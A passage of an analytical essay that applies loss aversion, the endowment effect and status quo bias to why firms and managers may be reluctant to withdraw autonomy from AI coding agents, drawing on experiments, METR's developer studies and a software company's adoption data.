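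Getting used to the danger would have a different effect. If the managers had lived with a known risk until it seemed normal, removing it would feel like a gain, but giving up the convenience would still feel like a loss, so λ would no longer cancel. They would withdraw only when K was above λ, or 2.25. At even odds, they would therefore accept an expected harm of up to about three times the benefit. A danger they have only just heard about does not yet seem normal, so on this account the best time to act on a warning is soon after it arrives. No experiment cited here tests that prediction.

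People may not adapt to a danger and a convenience together. Higgins, Kanze and colleagues (2018) suggest in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* that people may use more than one reference point at once, and that the status quo is not necessarily neutral. A manager could miss the saved hours while remembering that the firm once had no unreviewed code. The model allows only one reference point, so it would overstate how much such a manager had changed.

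It also simplifies by assuming that withdrawal removes the whole risk, and by leaving out switching costs and whatever the managers learn about b, H and p during the year.

The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that people value the benefit and the harm separately. If managers first subtracted the harm from the benefit and then judged the result, at even odds they would grant autonomy up to H = 1.36b instead of 0.98b. They would still withdraw it only above 2.45b, because after full adaptation they feel no benefit from which to subtract the harm. The gap would therefore shrink by about a quarter.

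### Rare harms

The dangers that worry people most about AI systems are usually less than 50% likely. Suppose the chance of harm is 1% and the harm would be 100 times the benefit b. The expected harm then equals b, and someone who went by expected value would be indifferent between keeping and withdrawing the autonomy. But people who read "1%" give it a weight of 0.040, and 100^0.88 is 57.5, so K is about 2.3. They would withdraw the autonomy without much hesitation, even after full adaptation.

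So when people know the probability of a rare danger as a number, the model predicts that they will withdraw autonomy too quickly, the opposite of what the argument claims. This result depends heavily on the weighting. If they took the 1% at face value, K would be 0.58, and they would keep autonomy that they would not have granted.

Tversky and Kahneman warn that their formula fits well only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them. Their own results support this warning. The students judged a 1% chance of losing $200 as bad as a sure loss of $3, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as a sure loss of $14. The formula predicts about $5 and $10. Both of the students' answers exceed the expected losses of $2 and $4, so they exaggerated the risk, but by very different amounts.

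People who work with an agent every day mostly learn about its dangers from experience rather than from descriptions. In 2004, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read a description of a gamble with people who learned its odds by drawing outcomes one at a time. Those who read the description chose as though rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while those who drew outcomes tended to choose as though rare outcomes were less likely, partly because many of them had drawn few or no rare outcomes.

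Experience with an AI agent would have the same bias. If the yearly chance of harm is 1%, about 95% of firms will go five years without seeing any. Staff who came to see the risk as half its real size would have a K of only 0.29 and would grant the autonomy again.

A reported risk of 1% and five quiet years therefore have opposite effects on the same managers. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how recent and vivid the report is. If the quiet years have more influence and the agent stays, an observer might attribute this to loss aversion when the managers have stopped believing in the danger. Asking the managers to estimate the risk would distinguish the two explanations.

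### How strong loss aversion is

The size of the gap depends on λ, and only on its value in January. At λ = 1 the thresholds are equal. Below 1, people care more about gains than losses and the gap reverses, so they would grant autonomy at a level of danger that would later make them withdraw it.

The largest review of the evidence supports a figure close to 2. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles published or circulated between 1992 and 2017. They put the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. A λ of 1.955 would raise the granting threshold from 0.44 to 0.51.

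The estimates vary considerably around the mean. In the working-paper version, Brown and colleagues report a median estimate of 1.69, and the study features they recorded explain only 14.4% of the variation between estimates. Unpublished papers reported values about 0.27 lower than published ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. A narrower review by Lukasz Walasek and colleagues, which reanalysed the raw data from 17 articles with a single model, estimated just 1.31.

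Brown and colleagues left out studies that inferred loss aversion from buying and selling prices, and 83% of the studies they counted used money as the reward. So even a reliable average for λ would describe people's feelings about lotteries better than their feelings about a tool they use at work.

Some researchers doubt that loss aversion is a general effect. Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argue that the evidence does not show that losses, on balance, have more impact than gains, and that social scientists have kept believing in loss aversion regardless. Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021) traces David Gal's doubts to an experiment he ran as a graduate student in 2003. People who owned a mug valued it more than people who didn't, as usual, but most of them seemed not to care much about the mugs. Gal began to suspect that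 inertia explained the result.

Inertia and loss aversion would affect withdrawal differently. An inert firm would be as slow to take autonomy back as it was to grant it. If an administrator restored the prompts that ask staff to approve the AI's actions, loss-averse staff would object, while indifferent staff would accept the change.

Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, replied that Gal and Rucker had overstated their conclusion but had a worthwhile message. Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2019, in the journal's 2020 volume) defended loss aversion more forcefully in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, using data from 17,720 people across five samples. Critics had complained that the evidence relied on students, for whom the sums were large. The five samples included over 3,000 millionaires, and some of the gambles involved no more than €6.

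One study offered 360 European car buyers a series of coin tosses, each with a possible gain of €6 and a possible loss that rose from €2 to €7. Someone who accepted a possible loss of €2 but refused €3 had a loss aversion score (λ) of 6/3, or 2. People with more knowledge and experience of a subject were less loss averse, but people at every level of knowledge and experience showed some loss aversion, according to the published abstract of *Moderating Loss Aversion*.

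That finding has an odd consequence for the argument about AI. One might hope that a year with the agent would make the managers less loss averse and so more willing to give it up. In the model it makes no difference, because λ has cancelled out by then. What counts is how loss averse they were in January, when they knew least about agents and λ was probably at its highest. (Earlier studies disagree about experience. Mrkva and colleagues mention one in which experienced traders were more loss averse than inexperienced ones.)

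In *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, Zeif and Yechiam (2022) suspected that the list itself produced much of the effect. In another of Mrkva and colleagues' lists, the possible gain was $100 and the possible losses were $10, $25, $50 and $100. None of the losses exceeded the gain, so every careless refusal looks like loss aversion. Zeif and Yechiam calculated that a person who answered at random would have an average λ of 3.47.

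The researchers first repeated the original tasks with 400 people online and got much the same result. Only 23% accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6. Then they made the losses range equally far above and below the gain and shuffled the order. This time, 51% accepted the same bet. When they gave people $8 and let one of the gambles count for real, 69% accepted it.

Loss aversion did appear at larger sums, weakly at $40 and clearly at around $100, though it was still well below the 1992 figure. Zeif and Yechiam conclude that λ depends heavily on how much is at stake. The table shows the granting threshold implied by each estimate, with the withdrawing threshold held at 1.

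| Estimate | λ | Granting threshold (1/λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 2.25 | 0.44 |
| Brown and colleagues, mean | 1.96 | 0.51 |
| Zeif and Yechiam, about $100 | 1.54 | 0.65 |
| Zeif and Yechiam, about $40 | 1.16 | 0.86 |
| Zeif and Yechiam, $6, imaginary | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| Zeif and Yechiam, $6, real | 0.64 | 1.56 |

The comparison is rough, because Zeif and Yechiam assumed an exponent of 1 in their main analysis. But it suggests the gap should be widest where the benefit and the harm are both large. Someone who skips a few approval clicks a day has little at stake, and may be no more reluctant to bring the prompts back than they were to turn them off. For a firm deciding about a year's releases, a λ between 1.5 and 2 seems a reasonable guess.

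People also differ more than the averages suggest. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. The bet loses money on average, but 60% took it, compared with 28% of a student sample. The 87 experts surveyed had expected 30% of the public to take it.

Across three surveys with 3,000 people in total, about half of respondents were "loss tolerant", meaning their λ was below 1. Fondness for gambling alone does not explain this, since only 39% of the public preferred an even chance of $15 to a sure $5.90 when there was nothing to lose. Chapman and colleagues think earlier research missed loss tolerance mainly because it relied on students, and partly because many experiments never offered a losing bet that a loss-tolerant person could accept.

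These results are hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis, in which samples from the general population had somewhat higher values of λ than students did. The economist Colin Camerer co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement isn't between rival groups of researchers. Offering people a losing bet directly seems the better way to test whether loss tolerance exists, since an experiment without such a bet can hardly detect it. The sums were small, though, and Zeif and Yechiam's results suggest that fewer people would have been loss tolerant with more at stake.

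If half of the public is loss tolerant, loss aversion can't make everyone reluctant to withdraw autonomy from AI. A loss-tolerant user would grant autonomy too easily and then withdraw it at a lower level of danger than they first accepted. However, loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability. If managers and engineers resemble that group, the people who decide about AI agents at work are more likely than average to leave autonomy in place at a level of danger they would not have accepted when granting it.

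### Loss aversion and the choice to delegate

None of these experiments involved AI, but *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, a *Management Science* study by Jesse Bockstedt and Joseph Buckman, did. Participants could delegate a decision task to a human assistant or to an AI. Some earned money for good performance, while others started with a sum and lost money for poor performance.

The participants strongly preferred the human assistant when they stood to gain, even after the AI had done better at the task, but they delegated to humans and AI at similar rates when they stood to lose. The result held across tasks of differing complexity and different amounts of money. Bockstedt and Buckman found evidence that the prospect of a loss made people more aware of the situation, and that this awareness caused the change.

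In this experiment, the threat of a loss made people more willing to use AI, while in the model it makes them hesitate before granting autonomy. The two results are compatible because the losses are different. Bockstedt and Buckman's participants could lose money if the task went badly, whoever did it, so using an AI that performs better was a way to avoid the loss. The coding firm's managers fear a harm that the AI would cause.

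If a real firm pays penalties for late releases, its managers may turn to the agent in January to avoid them and keep it a year later for the same reason. That would raise both the granting and withdrawing thresholds, but wouldn't necessarily widen the gap between them. The study's participants also ended up with no preference for either assistant, which isn't the same as being reluctant to give the AI up. To test for that reluctance, Bockstedt and Buckman would have had to let people work with the AI for a while, tell them about a danger, and then offer them the human assistant instead.

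## Possession, defaults and the price of giving AI up

Economists have studied how people respond to losing something they use by giving them an object and asking what they would sell it for. These experiments fit the argument about AI better than coin tosses, which measure how people feel about losing money.

### The price of a mug

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) used coffee mugs to test whether people value a good more once they own it. In their first experiment, 44 students at Cornell University began by trading tokens that the experimenters would exchange for a stated amount of cash. Buyers and sellers named the same median price, and the students made as many trades as economic theory predicts.

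The experimenters then gave every second student a mug that cost $6 in the campus bookstore. If owning a mug didn't affect how much students valued it, about half of the mugs, or 11, should have been sold. In four successive markets, the students made 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered $2.75 in the first market and $2.25 after that. The students had just traded tokens under the same rules, so neither confusion nor a habit of haggling easily explains why so few mugs sold.

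Buyers might simply have disliked spending their own money. To check, the researchers added a group of "choosers", who had no mug and decided at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the cash. Choosers and sellers could go home with exactly the same things, but the sellers already had the mug. These were the median values:

| Experiment | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
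| 77 students | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| 117 students, price tags left on the mugs | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

Having the mug roughly doubled the price people put on it, which is the kind of difference the argument's fourth premise requires. Kahneman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Knetsch that involved no money. When students could choose freely between a mug and a bar of Swiss chocolate, 56% took the mug. When students already had a mug and could swap it for chocolate, 89% kept the mug, and when they started with the chocolate, only 10% swapped it for a mug.

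The coding firm's managers differ slightly from the mug sellers. A seller gets cash for the mug, while managers who restore review reduce the risk of a breach, which they already feel as a loss.

### The option already in force

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one, they had inherited money from a great-uncle and had to choose an investment. Some inherited cash. Others inherited a portfolio with a large part already invested in one of the options, and read that the taxes and fees for changing it would be insignificant.

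When the choice was between a moderate-risk and a high-risk company, 40% of the students who inherited cash picked the high-risk one. The share was 56% when the great-uncle had already invested in that company and 37% when he had invested in the other. With four options, 32% of the students who inherited cash chose municipal bonds, compared with 47% when the money was already in those bonds and 21% when it was in another investment.

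Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised all their questions of this type in two equations. If N is the share of people who choose an option when nothing is yet in force, then

share choosing it when it is already in force = 0.17 + 0.83N

share choosing it when another option is in force = 0.83N

Suppose half of all firms would let a coding agent merge its work without review if they were choosing for the first time. By these equations, 58.5% would keep the arrangement if they already had it, and 41.5% would adopt it if they currently reviewed everything. Already being in place adds the most support to unpopular arrangements, so if only 10% of firms would choose unreviewed merging for the first time, about 25% would keep it if they already had it. The equations are based on unpaid students' answers to a questionnaire, so they are at best a rough guide to firms.

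One question resembled the coding firm's decision more closely. The students played the head of a consulting firm that could move between an older office building and a newer, better located one, with the new landlord paying the moving costs. Those in the older building said how much extra rent they would pay to move, and those in the newer one said how large a rent reduction they would need to leave. Measured on the same base, the better office was worth an average of 10.1% of the rent to students who didn't have it and 22.4% to those who did.

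Samuelson and Zeckhauser looked at the health plans of Harvard employees to see whether people behave this way when the choice is real. In 1980, 62% of those enrolled had a Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, and several rival plans became available over the following years. By 1986, 22.7% of new enrollees aged 42 to 51 chose the Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, but 43.1% of people the same age who had enrolled before 1980 still had it. In most years, fewer than 4% of employees switched plans.

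Some of them had a good reason to stay, since changing plans could mean changing doctors. When a cheaper version of the same plan that still let people choose their doctor became available, 466 employees moved to it within a year. This suggests that many would switch when they had little to lose by switching.

Data on retirement savings avoid that problem. Every year, university staff could change at no cost how they divided their contributions between two funds, but only 28% had ever done so. Only one in three said their original choice had been informed. However, new and long-standing participants mostly divided their money in similar ways, so these figures are better evidence of inertia than of a bias that led people away from what they would otherwise have chosen.

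### Having something and leaving it alone

The endowment effect depends on what a person has, while status quo bias depends on which option will continue if nobody acts. Loss aversion can cause both, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser found status quo bias even in questions that did not present gains and losses, such as which colour of car to buy. They concluded that loss aversion was not the only cause. People may want to avoid the effort of rethinking a decision, or to justify what they decided before. They also tend to regret a bad outcome more if they caused it by acting than if they allowed it by doing nothing. If the coding firm missed a deadline after its managers restored review, everyone would know that the managers had made that decision.

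An engineer who joins the firm in December has never had the convenience of merging code without review there, so she should show little endowment effect. She may still keep the practice because it is how the firm works. By contrast, a subscriber whose plan lapses at the end of the month has had the service for a year but will lose it if he does nothing.

That second case suggests a way to use inertia in favour of safety. If the agent's permission lapsed every three months unless a manager renewed it, the engineers might still feel its end as a loss, but the permission would end without anyone having to act. When a vendor makes autonomy the default, as Anthropic did with auto mode, inertia instead favours keeping it from the first day.

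### Whether anyone possesses a permission

The endowment effect may be weaker for permissions granted to AI, because a permission is not a physical object. Kahneman and colleagues mention that, in informal pilot experiments, the effect seemed more consistent when people physically received the object, and weaker when they received only a chance of getting it or a right to get it later. However, an engineer who uses a permission every day has more than a right to something in the future.

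They nevertheless expected the effect to extend well beyond objects. They argued that people's reference points often include the expectation that informal arrangements will continue, and predicted that firms would be reluctant to give up divisions and product lines they would never consider buying. Their experiments, in which students traded mugs, pens, binoculars and chocolate, did not test these predictions.

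They also give two conditions under which the effect should be absent or weak. The first is that the owner values the thing only for the cash it will bring, as with the tokens. If the firm's finance director knows that unreviewed merging earns £200,000 a year, she can compare that figure with the expected cost of a breach. The engineers have no such figure for an afternoon without code to check. The endowment effect should therefore be stronger among the engineers, who can't revoke the permission but can complain to those who can.

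The effect should also be weak when the owner can easily buy a perfect substitute. Someone who gives up a $20 AI subscription can usually buy it again the next day, so they have little reason to demand $100 for it. An engineer whose employer revokes an AI agent's permission can't buy that permission from anyone else, so this reason to expect a weak effect doesn't apply.

The argument relies on months of getting used to the convenience, so it matters whether the endowment effect strengthens with time. Kahneman and colleagues called the effect they found an "instant endowment effect" because it appeared as soon as students received a mug. If the same is true of AI, even an engineer who had worked with the agent's new freedom for a day would feel its withdrawal as a loss. But the updating rule, with a speed of 0.3 a month, would put that loss close to zero.

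Strahilevitz and Loewenstein (1998), in *The Effect of Ownership History on the Valuation of Objects*, found across four studies that people valued an object more as soon as they owned it, and more still the longer they had owned it. Past owners also valued an object more than people who had never owned it, and this increase appeared to depend on how long they had owned it before losing it. If the same is true of AI permissions, pressure to restore one could persist after a firm withdraws it, especially if the firm had allowed it for a long time.

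But longer ownership changes more than the reference point. Strahilevitz and Loewenstein also found that people came to see an object as more attractive over time, which is closer to attachment than to loss aversion. Kahneman and colleagues add that people may learn to make better use of what they own. An engineer who has spent a year writing instructions for the agent gets more out of it than she did at the start, so it could be quite reasonable for her to ask a higher price to give it up.

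### Objections to the endowment effect

In 2005, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued that the gap between buying and selling prices came from how researchers ran the experiments. When Plott and Zeiler trained participants in the pricing method, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous, buyers and sellers valued mugs at about the same price.

Kahneman and colleagues had already used the tokens to try to rule out misunderstanding. They had also run an experiment with 59 students in which they drew the price at random, so nobody could gain by misstating what the mug was worth to them. Sellers still asked for a median of $5.75, while buyers offered $2.25. When Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden repeated Plott and Zeiler's procedures in 2011, they again found no gap for mugs but did find one for lottery tickets.

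If Plott and Zeiler are right, the gap is a mistake that training can correct rather than a lasting preference. The prediction for an ordinary firm would hardly change, though, because its managers have had no such training.

John List's experiments with card and pin traders, published in 2003, raise a related doubt because experienced traders showed almost no endowment effect. One reply is that dealers are used to holding goods for resale, and Kahneman and colleagues never expected the effect for such goods. List weakened this reply a year later by showing that experienced card dealers also readily traded mugs and chocolate bars, which they didn't deal in.

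Practice may narrow the gap between buying and selling prices. Kahneman and colleagues reported that the two did not converge over repeated markets, but in one of their experiments, the ratio of the sellers' median price to the buyers' fell from 3.8 to 1.8 over five markets for mugs.

A more recent objection is that loss aversion may not cause the gap. If it did, people who turn down risky coin tosses should also demand high prices for their mugs. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap*, cites a paper in which Jonathan Chapman and colleagues found no correlation between the two in large representative samples. Simon Gächter, Eric Johnson and Andreas Herrmann had earlier found that car buyers who were more loss averse in gambles also showed a larger price gap for a toy car. The question is open, which is a further reason not to apply a λ measured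 with gambles to AI tools.

Charles-Cadogan's own contribution is a theory of how the gap arises. Let m be what the thing is worth when the person stands to lose nothing, as a chooser does. In the simplest version of his equations, where twice the amount matters twice as much, a buyer counts the money as a loss and a seller counts the thing as a loss:

willingness to pay = m/λ

willingness to accept = λm

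The selling price is then λ² times the buying price. If a mug is worth $4 to a chooser and λ is 1.5, a buyer would pay $2.67 and a seller would want $6. Modest loss aversion can therefore produce a price gap of more than two to one, and the ratio of selling to buying prices overstates how strong the loss aversion is.

The equations also imply that sellers' valuations should exceed choosers' by the same factor as choosers' exceed buyers'. In the experiment with 117 students the factors were 2.0 and 1.75, which is fairly close. In the one with 77 students they were 2.3 and 1.1, so buyers there hardly seemed to treat spending as a loss.

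Charles-Cadogan's main result is that the gap closes as a transaction becomes larger or more familiar only if λ falls towards 1. He has no new data, and in his numerical example he assumes that λ falls as the scale grows. Zeif and Yechiam found the reverse in their gambles, where loss aversion appeared only as the sums grew. Given List's traders, familiarity seems more likely than scale to lower λ.

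### What people would take to give up AI

The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2025 that generative AI gave Americans about $97 billion of benefit in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. They asked people whether they would give up these tools for a month in return for various sums, and put the average value to a user at about $98 a month.

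That figure is useful for measuring what AI is worth to its users, but it can't show an endowment effect. Suppose a chatbot saves one person five hours a month, and she values her time at about $20 an hour. She would want roughly $98 to give it up, even if having it had not changed its value to her. Someone else might have chosen $49 over a month of access before he started using it, and might now want the same $98 because he has it.

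Comparing the $98 with the $20 that a typical subscription costs doesn't help either, because the $20 is what the company charges, and many subscribers would pay more. Even a true buying price can be lower than a selling price simply because people's budgets limit what they can pay but not what they can ask for. A selling price that rose from year to year wouldn't prove that people were adapting, because the tools improved over the same period.

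To isolate the effect of having AI, researchers would need a group of choosers, people without access who could take either a month of it or cash. Such people are hard to find now that anyone can use a basic chatbot for free. Researchers could solve this problem by giving a new tool that nobody has yet to a random half of the participants.

### Developers who would not give up AI for a task

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, encountered people's reluctance to give AI up while studying how AI affects developers' speed. In an experiment with data from February to June 2025, it had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In August 2025 it began a new experiment to see whether better tools had changed this.

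The new experiment had 57 developers, ten of them from the original study. METR paid them $50 an hour to work on their own open-source projects. The developers described each task before starting it, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. They recorded how long each task took, and METR collected data on more than 800 tasks.

More developers than before declined to take part in METR's study because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers METR surveyed said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. Some were also less likely to finish a task if METR had ruled out AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks.

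As a result, METR doesn't trust its own estimates. The returning developers appeared to be 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI would have helped most, so METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger.

The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) reports that METR couldn't repeat its study because developers refused to take part. This is an overstatement, since 57 developers took part and METR judged that the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks.

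These developers may have got used to AI and felt its absence as a loss. One compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. This could reflect a shifted reference point, but an Uber is also faster than walking, whether or not someone is used to it.

On the other reading, the developers expected the work to take much longer without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR favours this explanation, based on its interviews and surveys, and thinks that lower pay than the original study's $150 an hour probably contributed too.

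The pay cut could matter a great deal. Suppose that a developer values her time at $100 an hour, and that METR pays her for every hour of a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. Working without AI takes her an extra 18 hours, which she values at $1,800. She would submit the task if METR paid $150 an hour, because she would receive $2,700 for those hours, but not if it paid $50, because she would receive only $900. She would behave differently in the two studies without having become any more attached to AI.

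Her expectation could also be wrong. METR warns that developers' own estimates of their speedup can be quite unreliable, and in the original study developers believed AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down. A developer who refuses to give up AI because of such a mistake isn't showing loss aversion, even though giving it up wouldn't slow her down. Some people also just enjoy the tools. One developer was torn about returning to the study because "I really like using AI!"

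METR's results are therefore good evidence that some developers will go out of their way to avoid working without AI, but weak evidence about why. They also concern losing the tool altogether rather than limiting its autonomy. A developer who would hate to write code without AI might not mind approving an agent's changes before they take effect.

Researchers could separate the readings by asking a developer to price the use of a new AI tool on each task. She would first estimate how long the task would take with and without the tool. For a random half of the tasks, the researchers would tell her that the tool was hers to use and ask for the lowest payment she would accept to do without it. For the rest, they would tell her that nobody had yet decided whether she would get the tool, and ask at each price whether she would prefer the tool or the money. A random draw would then set the price,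 as in the experiment with the 59 students, to give her a reason to answer honestly.

If the tool would save her three hours and she values her time at $80 an hour, she should name about $240 in both cases. If she asked for $400 when the tool was already hers, the extra $160 would come from having it. To find out whether the premium grows as people adapt, the researchers could give some developers the tool a week before the test and others six months before. The tool would have to be new to everyone, because a developer who uses AI every day probably feels that she already has it, whatever the researchers tell her.

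### The reversal test

A firm can hardly run such an experiment before deciding whether to bring review back, but its managers could try a thought experiment. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed one in *The Reversal Test* (2006) to test whether people opposed enhancing human intelligence merely because they favoured the status quo.

The test applies to anything that could go up or down. If someone thinks an increase would be bad, the next question is whether a decrease would be good. If they think both would be bad, they should be able to explain why the present level is the best one. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

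The coding firm's managers say it would be a mistake to reduce the agent's freedom by restoring review. They could then ask whether to increase it, for example by letting the agent release software to customers on its own. If they reject that too, they must explain why the agent's current level of freedom is exactly right. That would be a strange coincidence, because they chose the level in January, before they knew the risk was 3%.

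The managers may have a good explanation. Engineers can undo a bad merge before it reaches customers, but they can't undo a release as easily. That would be a reason to stop at merging. Going back to review may also be more trouble than it is worth. Bostrom and Ord accept that the difficulty of a transition can justify staying put, so the test only shifts the burden of explanation to the managers.

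Bostrom and Ord also devised a double reversal test, in which inertia comes to favour the option it first opposed. Suppose that the agent's vendor drops an automatic security check, which would raise the yearly risk of a breach from 3% to 6%, and the firm hires reviewers to hold it at 3%. A year later the vendor restores the check, and with the reviewers still in place the risk falls to 1%. The managers could then dismiss the reviewers and return to the 3% risk that they accept today.

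If they would dismiss the reviewers, their choice not to restore review today is at least consistent. If they would keep them, they apparently think review is worth its running costs, so they need another reason not to restore it. The obvious one is the cost of getting the reviewers back, which the real firm would still have to pay because, unlike the imagined firm, it hasn't already done so.

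## What a firm gives up when it goes back

To restore review, the coding firm needs reviewers, but the engineers who used to review code have spent a year on other work. Its managers have also promised customers release dates that leave no time to read the code. These obstacles would remain even if nobody at the firm minded losing the agent's freedom. A firm that keeps its agent after a warning may have loss-averse managers, or it may simply be short of the reviewers and time it needs to go back.

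### Whether a firm can be loss averse

Any loss aversion in a firm's decisions has to come from the people who make them, and putting those people in a group does not remove it. Economists had found that people invest less in a favourable gamble when they see its results often, presumably because they notice more of the small losses. Matthias Sutter ran the experiment with teams in 2007 and found the same effect, although teams invested more than individuals overall.

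Sometimes a firm's reluctance comes from particular managers. Barry Staw and colleagues followed 132 Californian banks over nine years and reported in 1997 that banks tended to write off problem loans after senior managers had left. Their study was about people's urge to justify their earlier decisions, which is different from loss aversion. Still, the manager who approved unreviewed merging in January may be the wrong person to decide whether to end it.

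Personal incentives can keep an agent in place even without bias. Suppose restoring review would certainly cost the head of engineering a £10,000 bonus, while a breach would cost her a job worth £100,000 to her. If the risk of a breach is 3%, keeping the agent costs her £3,000 on average, so she keeps it however much a breach would cost the firm.

### How a gain becomes a target

In 1963, Richard Cyert and James March proposed that a firm's goals adapt to experience, much as a person's reference point does in the updating rule. Let G(t) be the firm's goal in period t, E(t) what it achieved, and C(t) what comparable firms achieved. Then

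G(t+1) = uG(t) + vE(t) + wC(t)

where the weights u, v and w add up to 1. If w is zero, this is the updating rule again, with v as the speed of adaptation. The last term makes the difference when a firm goes back, because its competitors may not go back with it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that we can put into the formula. It studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within twelve months. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, that each engineer got merged per month. The study tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026.

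Suppose the company then gave up AI and its output fell back to 21, while its competitors stayed at 44. With made-up weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its goal would gradually fall from 44 and settle at about 30. The company would then miss its goal by nearly a third every month, even though it was producing as much as it did in early 2025.

Individual workers may feel a similar pressure. Stackpole's *‘AI gravity’ is pulling you toward dependency. Here’s how to push back* reports the opinion of Eric So, a professor at MIT's Sloan School of Management, that people find it hard to resist demands for more output once they can't tell which of their peers are using AI. He offers no measurements of this pressure.

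The announcement itself hardly changed output at the company. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use. But the standard had changed in June 2025, ten months before the company met it. If people compare outcomes with what they expected, as Kőszegi and Rabin propose, managers could have felt 30 pull requests a month as a loss before anyone had produced 44.

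A raised target then affects other decisions. One developer quoted in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) used AI to draft and review a 90-page document in two days instead of two weeks. If a manager starts allowing only two days for such documents, there is no longer enough time to produce them the old way.

Next, the firm loses posts, often without redundancies. In April 2025, Shopify's chief executive told staff to show why AI couldn't do a job before they asked to hire someone for it. Under a rule like that, a team of reviewers shrinks whenever someone leaves, without anyone having to decide to cut it. To rebuild the team, the firm must compete with other firms for recruits, and new reviewers need time to learn the code.

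At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on the coding agent Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. A firm that stopped using the agent would save that money, unless it had signed a long contract. If it kept the agent writing code and only restored review, it would save little and would also have to pay the reviewers.

Finally, superiors judge managers by the new figures. The company chose to measure the number of merged pull requests, regardless of who had checked them. If a manager restored review, her figure would fall at once, and no other figure on the report would rise to offset it.

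The company never withdrew anything, so the study cannot show whether its managers would have resisted. The setting was also unusually favourable because the company had no limit on spending for AI tools.

### The real cost of restoring review

The same study allows a rough estimate of what a return to the old standard of review would require. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on 39% of pull requests at the start and 21% at the end.

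The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. To get comments on 39% of pull requests again, with the same reviewers doing the same amount of work, the company would have to cut the number of pull requests to 21/39, or 54%, of the April 2026 level. Each developer would then produce about 24 a month, compared with 21 before the target and 44 at the peak, so the company would lose nearly all of its gain in output.

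This overstates the burden if reviewers could drop other work, and a silent approval may still involve careful reading. But the burden is real, and even managers who weighed gains and losses equally would count it. They would also notice that the share of changes developers later reversed had not risen. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though the measure could miss problems that build up slowly.

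Experience also makes the agent more valuable. In the more cautious of He and colleagues' models, AI raised a developer's output by about 12% at first and by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. If output measures the benefit, the benefit had nearly quadrupled. Managers with no bias would then tolerate nearly four times as much risk as when they started, whereas a λ of 2 would only double the threshold. (Pull requests are a poor measure of value, and productive developers may use AI more because they are productive, so the true increase could be much smaller.)

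In the company's code repositories created before 2022, adopting AI raised output by about 12%, which was not statistically significant, compared with 44% in newer ones. A firm like this could restore review for its old code and lose little. If its managers refused to do even that, switching costs would be a poor explanation for their refusal.

Employees' own estimates of these costs are harder to interpret. In 2009, Hee-Woong Kim and Atreyi Kankanhalli surveyed staff at an organisation that was about to introduce a new enterprise system, software that handles a company's orders and accounts. They drew on the research on status quo bias described earlier. Perceived switching costs were central to increasing resistance, while organisational support and a belief in the new system's value reduced it. Colleagues' opinions and employees' confidence in their ability to change affected resistance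 partly by changing how costly the switch seemed.

For an engineer who has worked with the agent for a year, human review is the new system, so the finding probably applies to her too. But Kim and Kankanhalli counted the effort people had already put into mastering the current way of working as a switching cost. People can't recover that effort whether they switch or not, so counting it is a bias. An engineer who says the switching costs are too high could mean lost hours, effort she has already spent or what her colleagues think. The firm would learn more by restoring review in one team for a month and measuring the delay.

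### Whether lost skill returns

Some switching costs come from lost skill, and some of the most direct measurements of that loss come from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks.

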